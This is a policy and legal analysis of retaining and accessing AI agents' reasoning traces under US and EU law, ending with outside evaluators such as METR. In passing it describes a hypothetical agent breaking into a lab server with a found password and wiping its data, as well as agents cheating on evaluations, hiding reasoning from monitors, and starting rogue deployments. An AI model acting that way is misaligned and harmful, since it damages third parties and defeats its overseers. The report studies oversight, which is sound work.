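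SB 53 offers one way to make trace retention enforceable without a new statute. A large developer that breaks its own published framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If the framework promised to keep internal agents' traces for a year, deleting them after 30 days could be a violation. A developer can avoid this risk by promising nothing about traces, and it may be able to change the framework later if it publicly explains the change.

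New York's RAISE Act originally went further. The version the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have required large developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. That duty might well have covered reasoning traces from the tests, but it did not extend to traces from ordinary work. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. A developer with business in Illinois would also have to check that state's SB 315.

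### Securities rules and AI prompts

Some industries had strict record-keeping rules long before language models existed. In the United States, Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 17a-4 requires broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for clients or themselves, to preserve communications relating to their "business as such". A firm must keep most of these communications for at least three years and produce them when the SEC or FINRA, the industry's own regulator, asks.

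Lawyers disagree about whether the rule covers an employee's exchanges with a chatbot. In *AI Prompts and Responses*, Diamond and Sheridan imagine a compliance officer who asks ChatGPT to draft his firm's procedure for supervising trades. The procedure omits important parts, FINRA asks who wrote it, and the officer has kept neither his prompts nor the answers. On one view, the rule did not require him to keep them, because communication requires another person and typing a prompt is like entering a formula in a spreadsheet. He could also argue that a compliance procedure is not part of the firm's business "as such", which is trading securities.

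Those who disagree point out that the prompt goes to another company, whose staff may read it, and that the reply looks like a message. FINRA already holds firms responsible for what their chatbots tell the public. Diamond and Sheridan also point out that the exchange would show how much care the officer had taken, which an examiner would want to know. The argument about "business as such" has also weakened since February 2026, when a federal court in Illinois rejected a firm's claim that it had no duty to retain text messages about compliance and outside sales.

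The SEC and FINRA have not settled the matter. A panel reported in PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026) thought that existing duties generally apply whether a person or an AI system did the work. If regulators come to agree, firms could face large penalties. In January 2025, the SEC penalised 12 firms a total of $63.1 million because their staff had used messaging channels that the firms did not preserve (Ramsden and Loring, *Ephemerality and Managing Records in the Age of AI*, 2026). Diamond and Sheridan think large penalties over AI records are unlikely under the SEC's current leadership, but advise cautious firms to use only AI tools that retain prompts and outputs.

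The arguments for keeping prompts are weaker for raw traces, which this debate does not cover. The compliance officer sent the prompt and received the answer. He may also have received a summary of the reasoning, which probably has the same status as the answer. The raw trace stayed with the developer, so it is hard to call it a communication that the firm sent or received. A firm that runs an open model on its own computers has every trace, and a regulator might compare those traces to internal memoranda. The firm would presumably reply that they are closer to an analyst's rough notes.

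Whichever side is right, the duty belongs to the broker-dealer. A bank employee's use of a chatbot does not make the chatbot's developer subject to Rule 17a-4, although the bank may demand a contract that lets it retrieve its records.

### Rules in preparation

The EU's technical standards are the most likely place for an answer on whether providers must keep reasoning text. The 2026 amendment instructs the Commission to request standards for the requirements on high-risk systems, which include logging. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the law. If the logging standard lists tool calls and outputs but omits reasoning, few providers will record more. The Commission must also publish guidance by 2 September 2027 on how providers should monitor systems after sale, and could use it to describe when a trace is necessary.

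US securities regulators seem less likely to give a direct answer. Diamond and Sheridan expect them to repeat that their rules are technology-neutral, which would leave each firm to decide what its chatbot records are.

### A trace deleted after 30 days

In a hypothetical case, a Californian developer uses an unreleased model as a research agent on its own servers. On 1 March 2027, while looking for a dataset, the agent finds a password in a public file, enters a university laboratory's server in Lyon and wipes two years of measurements. The developer's systems automatically delete the agent's raw trace on 31 March. The developer still has the tool logs, so it can show which commands the agent ran.

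The deletion would not breach the EU's log rules, because they do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest and research is not one of the high-risk uses. Being internal would not by itself exclude the agent, since the EU AI Act also covers systems that a provider puts into service for its own use in the Union. However, this agent ran in California. If a similar agent fell under the log rules in 2028, deleting its tool logs after 30 days would clearly break the six-month minimum, but deleting its reasoning trace would break it only if reasoning text counts as part of the log.

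The duties for general-purpose models are less clear-cut. The loss of two years of research could count as serious harm to property, which the Act lists as a serious incident. But the model is unreleased, and the Act largely exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. The Code, by Samwald and colleagues, is broader and asks signatories to manage risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. If the developer has signed and learns of the attack before 31 March, letting the trace disappear would be hard to reconcile with its commitment to document the chain of events and the root cause. If it learns of the attack in May, the AI Office could criticise its preparation but could not point to a missed retention period.

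The laboratory's loss is far below the $1 billion threshold in California's law, and nobody is hurt. The developer would have to file a report under that law only if the agent had deceived the developer to defeat its controls, in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. Deleting the traces would be a breach if the developer had promised longer storage in its own framework, but otherwise it probably would not be. The result is probably much the same under New York's amended act. The securities rules do not apply because the developer is not a broker-dealer.

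The general law of evidence is more likely than any of these to apply to the developer. In US federal courts, a party must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic records once it can reasonably anticipate a lawsuit. If the laboratory writes to the developer on 10 March with the address of the server that attacked it, a lawsuit is foreseeable from then on, and the developer has three weeks to suspend the automatic deletion. If it doesn't, and the trace cannot be recovered or replaced, a court can order measures to make up for the harm to the laboratory's case. If the court finds that the developer meant to deprive the laboratory of the evidence, it can tell the jury to presume that the trace was unfavourable to the developer, or even decide the case against the developer. Destroying a record to obstruct a federal investigation is itself a crime.

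If the laboratory doesn't discover the damage until May and nobody at the developer has noticed anything, the same deletion on the same day is probably lawful. Ramsden and Loring distinguish information that a company deleted on an established schedule from information that it lost despite a duty to preserve it, and they say that scheduled deletion can be quite proper. They also caution that not every output or intermediate event is a record that a company must keep.

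The developer's legal position therefore depends largely on when it could have foreseen a claim. The more closely a company monitors its agents, the more incidents it will discover within the 30 days and the more traces it will have to preserve. If it monitors them poorly, it may discover an incident only after the traces have been deleted, and in most cases it will have broken no retention rule.

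## What limits the power to make developers keep them?

For four and a half months in 2025, a US court made OpenAI keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, despite the company's promise to erase them, because newspapers wanted them as evidence in a copyright case. A court can order this for one lawsuit without any law on AI. A law requiring every developer to keep its traces at all times would have to satisfy European privacy law and, in the United States, the constitutional rules on searches and property.

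### The preservation order against OpenAI

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023, and other news organisations have since joined the lawsuit. They claim that OpenAI trained its models on their articles without permission and that ChatGPT reproduces those articles. To test the claim about reproduction, they asked for records of real conversations. OpenAI had kept tens of billions of conversations, but it deleted others within 30 days when users asked it to.

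In January 2025, Ona T. Wang, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence in the case, refused to order OpenAI to keep everything. She asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the conversations that users wanted deleted. By May, OpenAI had still not said whether it would do so without an order, so Wang's *Order* of 13 May 2025 required it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", with no end date. The duty applied even when a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it.

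Wang's *Order* of 16 May 2025 further explains her reasoning with a hypothetical ChatGPT user who has found a way to read Times articles without paying, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete everything. If such users delete more than others, a sample of the remaining conversations will understate the copying. OpenAI replied that the newspapers had no evidence that anyone behaved like this.

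In June, OpenAI (2025) objected that the order made it break its promises to hundreds of millions of users. People ask ChatGPT for help with household budgets and wedding vows, or to understand a relative's illness, and businesses give its models trade secrets. OpenAI also said that full compliance would take months of engineering time, although by the newspapers' own estimate at least 99.994% of the conversations had nothing to do with their claims. Its objection was especially good for the API, where customers can't delete individual logs and all logs expire after 30 days, so nobody could use deletion to hide evidence, but Wang kept the API under the order.

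Sidney Stein, the district judge in charge of the case, rejected the objection on 26 June. He thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete their data because they were infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reports that Wang had told the parties the order was "not forever" and the data would not become public.

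The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most API customers, but not the Enterprise and Edu versions. It also had no effect on customers with zero data retention, because the company never stores their prompts and answers, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). An order to stop deleting records does not require a company to start making them, so a statute would have to require that explicitly.

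The newspapers and OpenAI later agreed to end OpenAI's duty to keep new logs as of 26 September 2025. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still requires OpenAI to keep what it had already set aside, except conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI must also keep preserving logs from accounts linked to websites the newspapers listed. OpenAI says only a small, audited legal and security team can open the stored data.

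### Twenty million conversations

The parties then argued about what OpenAI had to hand over. They had agreed on a sample of 20 million conversations that OpenAI had kept in the ordinary course of business. Wang's *Order* of 7 November 2025 required OpenAI to give the newspapers the whole sample after removing details that identified users.

In its December objection, OpenAI (2025) proposed searching the sample of 20 million conversations for passages from the newspapers' articles and handing over only the matches. Automated classifiers could then describe the other conversations without anyone reading them. The newspapers estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations were relevant, so the search would have produced between 200 and 1,200 conversations.

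OpenAI also warned that removing names, contact details and identifying numbers leaves much private information, including medical details, source code and trading strategies. In 2006, the internet company AOL published the search queries of 650,000 users without their names, and Times reporters identified one of them from her searches. If the food wholesaler's transcript were in such a sample, the driver's name would disappear, but his hospital stay and the dates and amounts of his payments might remain.

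Wang thought users had enough protection because the sample was a tiny part of the tens of billions of logs, OpenAI had removed identifying details, and a protective order restricted what the newspapers could do with the material. She also considered the irrelevant conversations useful, because OpenAI's defence relied on how people ordinarily use ChatGPT. Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes his view that she had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance.

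In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets of logs, one of 78 million and one of 10 million, and to agree with the plaintiffs on how to remove identifying details, according to the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026). These logs date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop its models reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). Any retention law carries a similar risk, because other people with a legal claim can ask for records that a company keeps for one purpose.

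### Did the order cover reasoning traces?

The filings suggest that Wang's order did not cover raw traces, although she never ruled on the point. The order does not define "output log data". A raw trace is technically output, since the model generates it token by token, but the people in the case used the word more narrowly. The newspapers had asked for users' queries paired with the responses. When Wang refused the broader request in January, she described it as covering "user conversations (e.g. end-user prompts and outputs)".

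In its June objection, OpenAI likewise defined the data as written prompts and outputs. It said the court had since limited the order to the text prompts and outputs that OpenAI was already preserving from consumer ChatGPT and the API. OpenAI also described the 20 million conversations as sets of prompts and outputs, as did Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). None of these orders and objections mentions reasoning traces. A reasoning summary shown to the user might count as part of a response, but the filings give little reason to think OpenAI had to preserve the raw trace behind it.

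This probably reflects what the newspapers asked for. A trace could matter in a copyright case if the model reproduced an article word for word in its reasoning and then paraphrased it in the answer. The federal rules let a party request data stored in any medium, so a future plaintiff could specifically request raw traces. The developer would struggle to argue that the traces were not records, but it could still object that they were irrelevant or too burdensome to produce.

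### How the duty to preserve evidence arises

A US company must preserve evidence once it can reasonably anticipate a lawsuit, even without a court order. It then usually tells its staff to suspend automatic deletion, an instruction lawyers call a litigation hold.

Courts generally treat prompts and outputs like any other electronic records, according to the law firm Katten's *Your AI Chats May Be Discoverable* (2026). The duty to preserve evidence covers records that a party controls, including those on another company's servers if the party can retrieve them. If the driver sued the wholesaler for dropping him, the wholesaler would have to keep the transcript of the payments task wherever it was stored. The wholesaler would be wise to keep the encrypted reasoning too, even though it could not read it. The developer, which would not be a party to the lawsuit, would generally have no duty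 to keep its own copy until it received a subpoena, a formal demand for evidence.

Relevance and proportionality limit the duty to preserve traces for litigation. Katten cites a 2025 ruling in the OpenAI litigation that certain chat logs were irrelevant, so Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e), which covers lost electronic evidence, did not apply to their accidental loss. The rule also does not apply if the party can restore or replace the missing records. A raw trace would be difficult to replace, because a second run of the same model may reason differently and tool logs do not record the agent's reasons.

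If the loss of records has harmed the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to repair the harm, such as letting the jury hear about the loss. The most severe penalties, such as deciding the case against the party that lost the records, require intent, so even gross negligence does not justify them. A party that disobeys an explicit court order faces separate penalties under Rule 37(b), so the newspapers had good reason to want such an order.

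The newspapers suing OpenAI are now seeking such penalties. In July 2026, they accused it of hiding its ability to search its data and of destroying evidence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (2026). They allege that the destroyed evidence includes millions of chat histories, and they want money and special jury instructions, according to *Newspaper groups seek ‘serious sanctions’ against OpenAI* by Crane-Newman, who writes for one of the plaintiffs. OpenAI denies violating a preservation order. The penalties could bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations it fought to withhold, according to Moreno's *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (2026).

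In the earlier hypothetical case, the duty to preserve evidence does little to help the university laboratory in Lyon if the laboratory discovers the damage only in May. To require that the trace be kept until then, a legislature would need a rule that applies before anyone anticipates a claim.

### Storage under the GDPR

In the EU, a rule requiring developers to keep reasoning traces would have to fit the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs information about identified or identifiable people. Under the data minimisation principle in Article 5, a company may process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. Under the article's storage limitation principle, it may keep the data in a form that identifies people only for as long as that purpose requires. A serious breach can lead to a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is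 higher.

The GDPR does not set retention periods in days or months. A developer could plausibly justify keeping traces for six months if it showed that investigations of agents often begin that late, but it could not justify keeping them indefinitely just because they might prove useful. Keeping the record of the driver's hospital stay needs further justification under Article 9, which restricts the use of health data.

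Replacing names and medical details with placeholders before storage would minimise the data, but it can destroy evidence. If the wholesaler's agent ranked the driver last because he had been in hospital, redacting that reason would remove the proof of discrimination. A developer could store the details separately under stricter access rules, but it would still be storing them.

A retention law would give developers a legal ground for keeping personal data, and could override a person's request for erasure during the retention period. However, Article 6 of the GDPR accepts a legal obligation as a ground only if it comes from EU or member state law. A US court order does not qualify, so OpenAI risked breaching European law by obeying Wang's order. The October agreement gives no reason for releasing the European conversations from retention, but doing so removed the most obvious conflict.

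### Digital Rights Ireland and Tele2

An EU retention law would also have to respect the rights to private life and data protection in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has repeatedly rejected laws that made companies keep communications data about nearly everyone, beginning with rulings in 2014 and 2016.

*Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) concerned a directive that required phone and internet companies to keep traffic and location data for between six months and two years. The data showed who had contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they had said. The court accepted that the data could help the police to fight serious crime, but still declared the directive invalid. Its reasoning has several steps:

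- Retention itself interferes with privacy, even if nobody ever opens the records, and people may come to feel that they are under constant surveillance.
- The directive covered practically the entire European population, including people with no link to any crime and those with a duty of professional secrecy, such as lawyers.
- It did not restrict access to what was strictly necessary or require a court or independent body to approve access beforehand.
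- It set retention periods without distinguishing between types of data according to their usefulness, and it did not ensure that companies would store the data securely and within the EU.

In Sweden, the telecoms company Tele2 stopped keeping the data after that ruling, and the regulator ordered it to start again. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), the court held that EU law prohibits general and indiscriminate retention of traffic and location data to fight crime. A country could require targeted retention if objective evidence linked the people or places concerned to serious crime, and if the law limited the data and the retention period to what was strictly necessary.

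The court later allowed some exceptions. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it accepted general retention for a limited time in response to a serious threat to national security. It also allowed authorities investigating serious crime to order companies to preserve data they already held, subject to court review. Such an order, sometimes called a quick freeze, closely resembles a litigation hold.

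A law requiring developers to keep every customer's raw traces would be much like the rejected directive. It would cover hundreds of millions of people, nearly all of them unconnected to any incident. In one respect it would be worse, because a trace can repeat what a person wrote, whereas the telecoms companies kept only details about a call, not what was said.

The analogy is imperfect, however. *Tele2* interprets a directive on the confidentiality of electronic communications, and a chatbot's developer is more a participant in the exchange than a carrier of other people's messages. The telecoms laws also existed to help the police investigate customers, while a trace law would mainly help people investigate the developer's product. A trace law would be easier to defend if it barred the police from using traces against customers. Storing the traces would still be an interference, and the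 government would have to explain why less data would not be enough.

### Agents with no customer

The court's reasoning applies much less to agents that a developer runs on its own systems. The privacy rights in these cases belong to people, and a model is not a person in EU law. If an agent tests code overnight and its trace contains no personal data, neither the GDPR nor *Digital Rights Ireland* prevents the developer from keeping that trace for years.

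Most internal traces will contain some personal data. The agent may read an employee's messages, copy a name from a web page or, as in the Lyon case, enter a server full of other people's research. The GDPR applies to companies established in the EU, and to others when they offer services to people there or monitor their behaviour. It might not cover a Californian developer whose agent only comes across a European's name, but a developer with European staff or offices should expect it to apply to some of its records.

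Even then, requiring developers to keep internal traces is easier to justify than requiring them to keep customers' traces. The law would cover a small number of companies, and the records would concern the systems whose conduct the law was trying to control. Employees would appear mainly in their professional roles. The Court of Justice has accepted compulsory records about employees before. In *Worten* (2013), it held that Portugal could require an employer to give labour inspectors immediate access to its record of working hours, provided that the inspectors needed that access to do their job.

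A trace that repeats an employee's instructions, mistakes and remarks about colleagues reveals more than a record of working hours. *Worten* therefore supports a duty to keep internal traces only if the law also restricts what the employer may do with them. Without such restrictions, an employer could use traces kept for safety as a detailed file on each employee.

### Compulsory records in the United States

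The main constitutional limit in the US is the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable government searches and seizures. The Supreme Court has treated a duty to keep records quite differently from a duty to show them to officials.

In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the US Supreme Court upheld rules under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 that required banks to copy customers' cheques and keep various records for up to five years. The court held that keeping a record was not a seizure, because the government could see it only through existing legal process, such as a subpoena. The bank had also been a party to the transactions and had its own interest in recording them. The court also upheld a duty on banks to report large cash transactions to the government, but did not decide whether this violated depositors' rights, because the depositors who sued had not shown that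 it affected them.

Banks at the time commonly returned used cheques to their customers, so the law made them copy documents they would otherwise not have kept. A developer that returns encrypted reasoning to a customer and deletes its own copy is in much the same position. *Shultz* suggests that Congress could require the developer to keep a copy, and an objection to the burden of storage would probably fail if the cost was reasonable.

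The comparison is weaker for content. A trace can contain a medical history or a company's plans, while a cheque contains a name, an amount and a date, and people at several banks may handle it. The Supreme Court has also become more protective of digital records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it held that the police generally need a warrant for extended records of a phone's location, even though the phone company holds them. A court might well apply the same reasoning to police access to customers' traces. It would have less reason to apply it if a safety regulator wanted the traces of a developer's own agents.

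In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city rule requiring hotels to show their guest records to any police officer on demand. A hotel owner who refused could go to jail for up to six months. The Court ruled by five votes to four that owners must have an opportunity to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they face punishment. The same ordinance required hotels to record details about their guests and keep them for 90 days. The hotels had not challenged the duty to keep the records, so the ruling left it in place.

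An AI regulator could comply with *Patel* by issuing a subpoena that the developer could contest before handing over its traces. If the regulator feared that the developer would delete traces in the meantime, it could ask a judge for a warrant without notifying the developer. The court allowed looser inspection rules for a few closely regulated industries, such as mining and firearms sales, but refused to include hotels. AI development has far less of a history of close regulation than those industries, so a regulator shouldn't count on this exception.

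A hotel register is also a poor model for a large store of traces because an officer can read a page of guests' names at the front desk, while an inspector would need search tools and probably copies to make sense of a million traces. A continuous feed to the regulator would raise a different problem from a single inspection. In 2019, a federal judge in New York relied on *Patel* to temporarily block a city law that required Airbnb and a competitor to hand over data on all their local rentals every month. A law that required developers to send every trace to the government would face a similar challenge.

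### Trade secrets

A developer might also argue that a retention law takes its property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for what it takes. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health and safety data in order to sell pesticides. The agency could disclose some of the data publicly and use it when assessing competitors' products.

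The outcome depended on what the government had promised when Monsanto submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for data that Monsanto marked as trade secrets, so disclosing it or using it for competitors could amount to a taking. Data submitted after 1978 had no such protection, because Monsanto knew how the EPA might use it and submitted it anyway in return for permission to sell. Even where a taking had occurred, Monsanto could seek compensation but could not stop the disclosure on this ground.

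*Monsanto* has little bearing on a law that only makes a developer store its own traces, because the developer keeps the secret and no competitor learns it. The developer's claim is still weak if a regulator reads the traces under strict confidentiality. The claim becomes much stronger if the regulator publishes the traces or lets a competitor use them for distillation.

US developers also do not generally need the kind of federal permission Monsanto wanted. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), which concerned a requirement that farmers give up part of their raisin crop, the Supreme Court refused to treat the right to sell raisins as a special government benefit. A government that made handing over traces a condition of selling an AI model might face the same objection. A law that promised confidentiality would avoid most of this dispute. It would also have to protect customers'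 secrets, such as the wholesaler's plan to drop its drivers in January, because the developer cannot give those away on the customer's behalf.

### Three designs for a retention law

A legislature could require developers to keep all their traces, only those of their internal agents, or only those connected to an incident or a monitoring flag. In all three cases compared below, the developer stores the traces, and officials need prior approval to read them.

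| What developers keep | EU privacy law | US constitutional law | What an investigator could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | Probably incompatible for customers' traces | Storage probably lawful | Little, if the retention period is long enough |
| Internal agents' traces | Probably compatible, with safeguards for staff and third parties | Storage probably lawful | Traces from customers' agents |
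| Traces linked to an incident or flag | Easiest to justify | Storage probably lawful | Anything that nobody notices before deletion |

A rule that developers keep every trace would help investigators most, because they often can't know beforehand which run will matter. In the EU, the rule would probably fail for the reasons given in *Digital Rights Ireland*. Strict access rules would help but would not be enough, because the court treated storage itself as an interference. The rule would also override every zero data retention contract and require developers to create a copy where they now have none. A US version would have good support in *Shultz*, but plaintiffs in unrelated lawsuits could ask for the traces, as the newspapers did with conversations that OpenAI had kept for other reasons.

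A law on internal agents would avoid most of these difficulties if it defined "internal" carefully. An employee who asks the company's chatbot about a medical appointment is using an internal system, but the trace has little safety value. The law could cover only runs in which a model can use tools during training, testing or the company's own work. It could also set a short retention period for traces containing health data unless an investigator asks for longer. The Lyon trace would then survive until May, but a similar trace from the wholesaler's agent might not, because the law would not apply to it.

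Keeping only traces linked to an incident interferes least with privacy, and resembles the quick freeze that the Court of Justice accepted in 2020. But a developer can freeze only traces that still exist when a warning arrives, so this design requires storing every trace it might cover for a short period. Requiring developers to store customers' traces for even 30 days would raise some of the objections to keeping everything, though the storage would be much shorter.

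Relying on flags also means that the developer's monitoring determines which evidence is kept. If the monitor misses a kind of misconduct, the traces that would reveal the failure are deleted on schedule. Wang was similarly concerned that deleted conversations might have differed from those that remained. The law could also require developers to keep a small random sample of unflagged traces, so that an outsider could estimate how much the monitor misses. The sample would contain information about people with no link to any incident, so it would need its own limits on size and access.

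A trigger would also have to apply to whoever holds the record. Under the newer arrangements for business customers, the developer may receive an alert while the transcript stays in the customer's cloud storage. An order to preserve the trace would then have to prohibit the customer from deleting the file and the developer from deleting the encryption key.

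## Who may read the traces, and for what purposes?

Neither the EU nor the United States gives anyone a general right to read raw reasoning traces. A developer's staff can read them because the company holds them. Everyone else needs the developer's agreement, a regulator's request or a court order.

| Reader | Source of permission | Form of trace | Permitted purposes | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
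| Developer's safety and abuse teams | Company policy for internal agents, customer terms for customers' data | Raw, mostly through automated monitors | Detecting misuse and misconduct | Approved reviewers, access logs |
| Developer's training teams | Company policy, consumers' privacy settings | Raw for internal runs, conversations from some consumers | Improving models | Opt-outs, exclusion of business data |
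| Business customers | Contract, or the licence of an open model | Summary or encrypted copy, raw with open models | Running and checking their own agents | Employment and data protection law |
| Outside evaluators | Voluntary agreement with the developer | Raw | Assessing risks and publishing conclusions | Confidentiality, redactions, exclusion of customer data |
| EU AI Office | Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act | Probably raw | Checking compliance, investigating systemic risks | Written reasons, a necessity test, deletion after use |
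| UK and US government institutes | Voluntary agreement with the developer | Depends on the agreement | Testing and research | Terms of the agreement |
| Police | Warrant or other legal process | Whatever exists | Criminal investigation | Usually a judge's approval for private content |
| Litigants | Requests under a court's supervision | Whatever exists and is relevant | The lawsuit | Protective orders, removal of names |

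### Inside the developer

Safety teams have the widest access. OpenAI analyses its agents' reasoning during training and deployment, looking for behaviour that is unsafe or departs from what the user wanted. It needs no outside permission to monitor its own agents. For customers' agents, the contract sets what safety teams may read and can be restrictive. Under Anthropic's June 2026 rules for its most capable models, for example, a reviewer could open a conversation only after a flag or a written request from the customer.

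Training teams also want to train models on some of the same text. Liberal.gr's *Anthropic* reported a change to Anthropic's consumer terms in August 2025, under which the company planned to train on the chats and coding sessions of anyone who did not opt out. The change excluded business, government and education customers and anyone using the API. Google informs account holders about training through its privacy policy and account settings, according to Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*. A user who agrees to share "chats" may reasonably wonder whether that includes reasoning they never saw.

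If the food wholesaler's agent ran on Anthropic's API, a safety reviewer might be allowed to open step 5, in which the agent noticed that its login opened personnel files, while a colleague who trains models might not be. Both may use the same database, so the company has to set different access permissions for each. Developers may also have reason to keep even their own traces out of some kinds of training, because a model can learn to hide what reviewers are looking for.

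### Business customers

Customers of closed models usually get a summary or an encrypted copy of the reasoning trace, while users of open models get the full trace. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes open models that label content according to a policy the operator writes and provide their full chain of thought. A shop that uses one to moderate reviews can read the model's reasoning for rejecting a particular review and decide which of its staff may read it.

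### METR's pilot with four developers

The fullest published example of outsiders reading raw traces comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its pilot assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026 and asked whether agents working inside AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) sets out how it worked:

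1. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. They also supplied non-public information about the models' capabilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could publish.
4. METR wrote the public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

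Because METR had access to the models, it could set its own tasks and read the resulting reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) mentions eight open-ended challenges, ranging from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. It also describes agents that cheated on evaluations while appearing to succeed. A raw trace can help expose such cheating because the model may write that it has found a way around the task, a detail that a summary may leave out.

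METR depended on the companies for other evidence. They privately reported some incidents and provided information about the models' architecture, from which METR concluded that none of the companies' most capable models could carry out long chains of dependent reasoning without writing them down. The companies also said they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. Someone reading the traces could not easily have checked this, because reasoning trained to look legible might look much like reasoning that was legible without such training.

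METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. No company could veto this conclusion, which METR considers a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements that required it to submit certain reports for approval.

The companies still had considerable control over the evidence. They could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR noted a redaction in the report only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. The report therefore omits some interesting supporting details without a note. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

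Any participant could also have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its information. Four companies appear in the report, but an outsider cannot tell whether a fifth joined and left. METR offered this option partly because it needs good relationships with developers. It doesn't accept payment for risk assessments, but METR's *Featured Research* says that companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and free use of their models. An evaluator has a reason to be tactful if a company can refuse to work with it again, even if the company doesn't pay it.

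### A proposal for qualified third-party access

In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposes that developers routinely give "qualified third parties" raw, unsummarised traces through an API, on clearly stated terms. Governments, accredited researchers, embedded evaluators and independent verification organisations would qualify, but the general public and ordinary customers would not.

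The proposal came out of a scoring exercise. The researchers collected 21 candidate disclosures that could show whether a model's reasoning remains possible to monitor, and gave each one to five points on five questions:

- How much does the disclosure reveal about monitorability?
- Does a validated way of measuring it exist?
- Can an outsider verify the result without trusting the developer?
- How easily can the developer collect and report it?
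- How likely are developers to adopt it, given their commercial secrets and current practice?

Third-party access to traces scored highest, with 22 out of 25. A test that rewords a model's reasoning to see whether the model's performance drops scored 20; a drop would suggest that the original wording contained a hidden code. Incidents in which a model got past a real monitor scored 18, but Davies and Bearman expect developers to resist releasing these. Training aimed at keeping reasoning monitorable scored lowest, with 11, largely because outsiders can't verify it and developers consider the information sensitive.

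Access scored so well partly because it lets others check a developer's other disclosures. A developer can publish a score for how readable its model's reasoning is, but nobody else can reproduce that score without access to the reasoning. The researchers pair access with details of the model's architecture, since a model might write a trace while doing much of its reasoning elsewhere. Architecture details scored only 17, with two out of five for likelihood of adoption.

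These scores are rough. One of the original paper's two authors assigned them and the other reviewed them, and they then consulted about ten specialists. They defined only the top and bottom of each scale, so a three or a four is a judgement. Trace access received four points for likely adoption, which seems generous given how hard developers try to hide traces from paying customers. But even with two points, access would total 20 and still be the best measure of whether a model writes out the reasoning it needs.

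Davies and Bearman also audited what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. They reduced the candidates to five areas and found full disclosure in only one, how much reading traces improves on watching actions alone. In the other four, including third-party access, each company's disclosure was partial. They infer that the full set is feasible because at least one developer has reported each item. That inference is reasonable, but a partial report may cover only one type of task or only summarize traces, so it is weak evidence that developers would give outsiders access to the raw text.

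### The conditions developers set

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both described when they would share sensitive material. Davies and Bearman quote a passage saying that Google DeepMind may give evaluators "raw chain-of-thought traces to bound latent capabilities". Evaluators would use the traces to estimate the most a model could do, including things it does not show in its answers. Access must be proportionate to a specific assurance objective, so a general request to look for anything worrying would probably fail.

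Anthropic has given broader access to one organisation, METR. In October 2026, six METR employees became embedded evaluators, with access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists four requirements that Anthropic expects evaluators of its leading models to meet: expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. Expertise includes noticing when an evaluation has failed, for instance because the model was pretending to share its developer's aims.

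Even METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. It could therefore investigate an internal research agent like the one in the Lyon case, but it could not read the wholesaler's transcript. The privilege exclusion could also matter after an incident. Under US law, a trace does not become privileged just because a lawyer reads it, but analysis that a company's lawyers commission may be privileged.

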